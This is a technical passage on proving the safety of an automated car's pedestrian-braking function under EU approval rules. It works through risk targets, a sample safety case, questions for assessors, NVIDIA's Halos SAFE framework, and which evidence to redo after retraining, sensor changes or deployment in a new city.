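The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, requires manufacturers to show that the system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. This resembles a pooled target with a ceiling for each condition, except that each ceiling depends on how well people drive in that scenario. A proof that covers only clear days helps with the overall comparison but not with the comparison for a scenario in snow.

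The EU's suggested overall limit, given in a footnote, is one death per 10 million hours of operation. A car that averages 25 miles per hour and meets a pedestrian in its path every 1,000 miles has one such encounter every 40 hours. At the running example's target, it would fail to brake in time once in 400,000 hours. To stay within the EU's limit, at most 1 in 25 of these failures could kill somebody, even if the car caused no other deaths. An unbraked collision at 54 km/h is probably deadlier than that, so a real application might need a stricter target.

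The regulation requires some physical tests whatever the proof covers, and it doesn't allow simulation to replace them. The authority may also test any performance requirement itself. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h.

The rule about people who step into the lane is hard to meet on snow. It applies in all weather but assumes a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the running example's figure for a dry road. At 20 km/h, the rule can leave the car only 4 metres to stop, but braking on snow takes almost 8. Driving more slowly doesn't solve the problem, because the rule then also reduces the stopping distance it allows. A manufacturer would have to justify different parameters for snow or exclude snow from the ODD.

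Car parks may be an easier place to start using proofs, partly because indoor ones have no snow or fog. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, a step toward lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. The manufacturer declares the smallest road user that the system can detect, and testers place an object of that size behind a curve or on a ramp. A proof about a lidar checker also specifies a minimum size. At 10 metres, roughly the stopping distance from 30 km/h on a dry surface, the checker's gap would be about 9 centimetres with the setting described earlier.

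### A safety case for pedestrian braking

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that Socha and colleagues released with a complete safety case. The table below gives a much shorter safety case for the running example. It combines the pooled target with a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 encounters for each condition, and assumes that the function fails up to three times as often on the road as in the simulator.

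The accepted risk is 5%. Tests outside clear daytime conditions account for 2 percentage points of this, two estimates about broken assumptions account for half a point each, and doubt about the proof accounts for the other 2.

| Statement | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The five conditions cover the whole ODD, and their weights are right | Measured limits for light and visibility; fleet logs that people have labelled | The weights of snow and fog |
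| The function never fails on a clear day if the proof's assumptions hold | A certificate checked by a separate program; a proof about braking; 3,000 clear-day runs as a check | 2% proof doubt |
| At most 1 in 1,000 clear-day encounters breaks an assumption | 5,296 recorded encounters with no broken assumption | Breaches that the recordings don't show |
| At most 1 in 100 of those encounters ends in a failure | 1,587 failure-free simulated encounters with a broken assumption | Whether the simulated breaches are realistic |
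| The function meets both targets in the other conditions | Failure-free runs: about 15,300 at night and 11,735 each in rain, snow and fog | Whether the runs are independent |
| The real failure rate is at most three times the simulated one | Track comparisons at night and in bad weather, with dark and reflective clothing | Causes of failure missing from the simulator |

The second statement is hypothetical, because no existing method can prove it for a full-sized perception system. The last statement is also hard to support, because track tests can include only a few kinds of snow and fog.

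The safety case needs about 55,100 simulated runs. Without the proof, the same targets and simulator allowance would require about 109,600, so the proof saves about half the runs instead of the 80% in the simplest calculation. At the earlier simulator prices, the saving is about $900, which might not pay for people to inspect the 5,296 recordings.

The developer should report 97% confidence from the tests and measurements separately from 2% doubt about the proof. Both figures would fit in the EU application form's entry for the uncertainty of the results.

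### Questions for the assessor

An assessor should ask these questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later figures meaningless.

1. What counts as a failure, and where does the target come from? It is a bad sign if the developer chose either after seeing test results.
2. Who counted the encounters behind the weights? If the car's own detector did, the count leaves out the people it missed.
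3. Which inputs does the proof cover? "Clear weather" is not an answer. The developer should be able to produce the mathematical definition of the set and the list of assumptions.
4. Is the verified network the one in the car? A developer who verified it before rounding its parameters has proved something about a different network.
5. How often do the assumptions fail? An answer of "never", without recordings to support it, means that nobody has looked.
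6. What happened to earlier versions? Be suspicious of a test log that starts just after the last repair.
7. How does the function perform in its worst condition? A developer who offers only an overall failure rate may be hiding a problem in fog, or may not know about it.
8. Why should the simulator's results hold on the road? Realistic pictures are a poor answer. A good one compares braking in the simulator with braking on a track, including the cases where they disagreed.
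9. Which changes would invalidate the evidence? The developer should have a list before the first update.

### NVIDIA's Halos SAFE

NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software for self-driving cars, offers Halos SAFE (Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation) for collecting this kind of evidence. It presented the framework at its GTC conference in Berlin. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* reports the company's account, including its argument that no test fleet could drive enough to demonstrate a rate of one critical event in tens of millions of hours.

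Halos SAFE therefore combines simulation, software and hardware tests, road tests and monitoring of cars already in service. Each scenario has measurable conditions and performance criteria, so testers can repeat it and trace the results. The resulting documents are meant to support an application for approval. Partners include the testing company TÜV Rheinland and the carmakers Mercedes, Volvo and JLR. Motor1 notes that the framework is not itself a certification and doesn't guarantee that a car is safe.

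The article does not mention formal proof, and all the evidence it describes comes from tests and observation. A developer could add a proof to the same file but would still have to work out which tests the proof replaces.

### What to redo after a change

| Evidence | Network retrained | Camera moved | New city added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about braking | Keep | Keep | Check slopes, speeds and road grip |
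| Proof about the network | Rerun | Rerun with images from the new position | Keep, but check how often its assumptions hold |
| Simulation tests | Rerun | Update the simulated camera, then rerun | Reuse where encounters are similar; add tests where weights rise |
| Track comparisons | Repeat a sample | Repeat those that involve the camera | Add new kinds of road and weather |
| Weights | Keep | Keep | Measure again |

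Zhao and colleagues argue that proofs take the least work to redo after an update, because they often need only small changes. Their survey mainly concerns motion control, where this is plausible. The braking proof doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it survives retraining as long as the perception contract stays the same. The developer does have to rerun the proof about the network. Ghalan and colleagues' verifier took only minutes per condition for a small steering network, but a retrained network may fail a proof that the old one passed. If it does, the developer would have to test clear days as well.

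None of the simulation results carry over to a retrained network. Tests of the new network aren't the duplicate tests that the EU regulation says manufacturers and authorities should avoid where possible when they approve a new software version. Rerunning all 55,100 simulations would cost about $900, so there is little reason to argue for keeping the old results. The developer can also replay old recordings through the new network, leaving out any that it was trained on. Some track tests need repeating too, because the new network may react differently to the simulator's artificial images.

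#### A moved camera

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to notify the authority of any change to the sensors or their installation, and the change then needs further assessment. Even a small change in a camera's angle can affect distance estimates. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the software judges distance from where a pedestrian's feet appear in the image. If the camera points half a degree away from its assumed angle, a person 26 metres away can seem to be 31 metres away.

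Manufacturers also have to state the tolerance on each sensor's angle. If the proof covers every angle within that tolerance, it remains valid when the sensor shifts within that range. Current methods can rarely prove the whole range, as the attempts with the runway network showed. If the sensor shifts beyond the tolerance, the developer needs new images for the proof, and the old recordings no longer show what the camera would see.

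#### A new city

When a car moves to a new city, its software stays the same, so old test results can still count. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues studied a similar case, in which a car's surroundings change from winter to summer. The assessor first states how likely it is that the car is at least as safe in the new conditions. In their example this is 90%, a judgement made plausible, but not determined, by a fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%. With that belief, 1,000 failure-free runs in the old conditions replace about 120 in the new ones, and further old runs add less and less. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

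Their method doesn't suit a move to a snowier city, where the car is probably less safe. The developer can reuse the test results separately for each condition. Suppose snow rises from 1.5% to 15% of encounters and the share on clear days falls from 80% to 66.5%. Meeting the pooled target then requires about 18,860 failure-free runs in snow, 7,125 more than the safety case contains. The existing runs at night, in rain and in fog are still enough.

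This works only if snowy encounters in the two cities are alike. If the new city has wider streets or faster traffic, the testers should draw new encounters from that city's profile. They also need to check the proof's assumptions there. If 1 in 100 clear-day encounters broke an assumption, instead of 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 100 of the encounters that broke one still ended in a failure, clear days alone would use up two-thirds of the failure target.

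Simulations are easy to rerun, so the track comparisons are the old evidence most worth reusing. A track test of braking on snow remains useful in another city if the car, its tyres and its software are the same.
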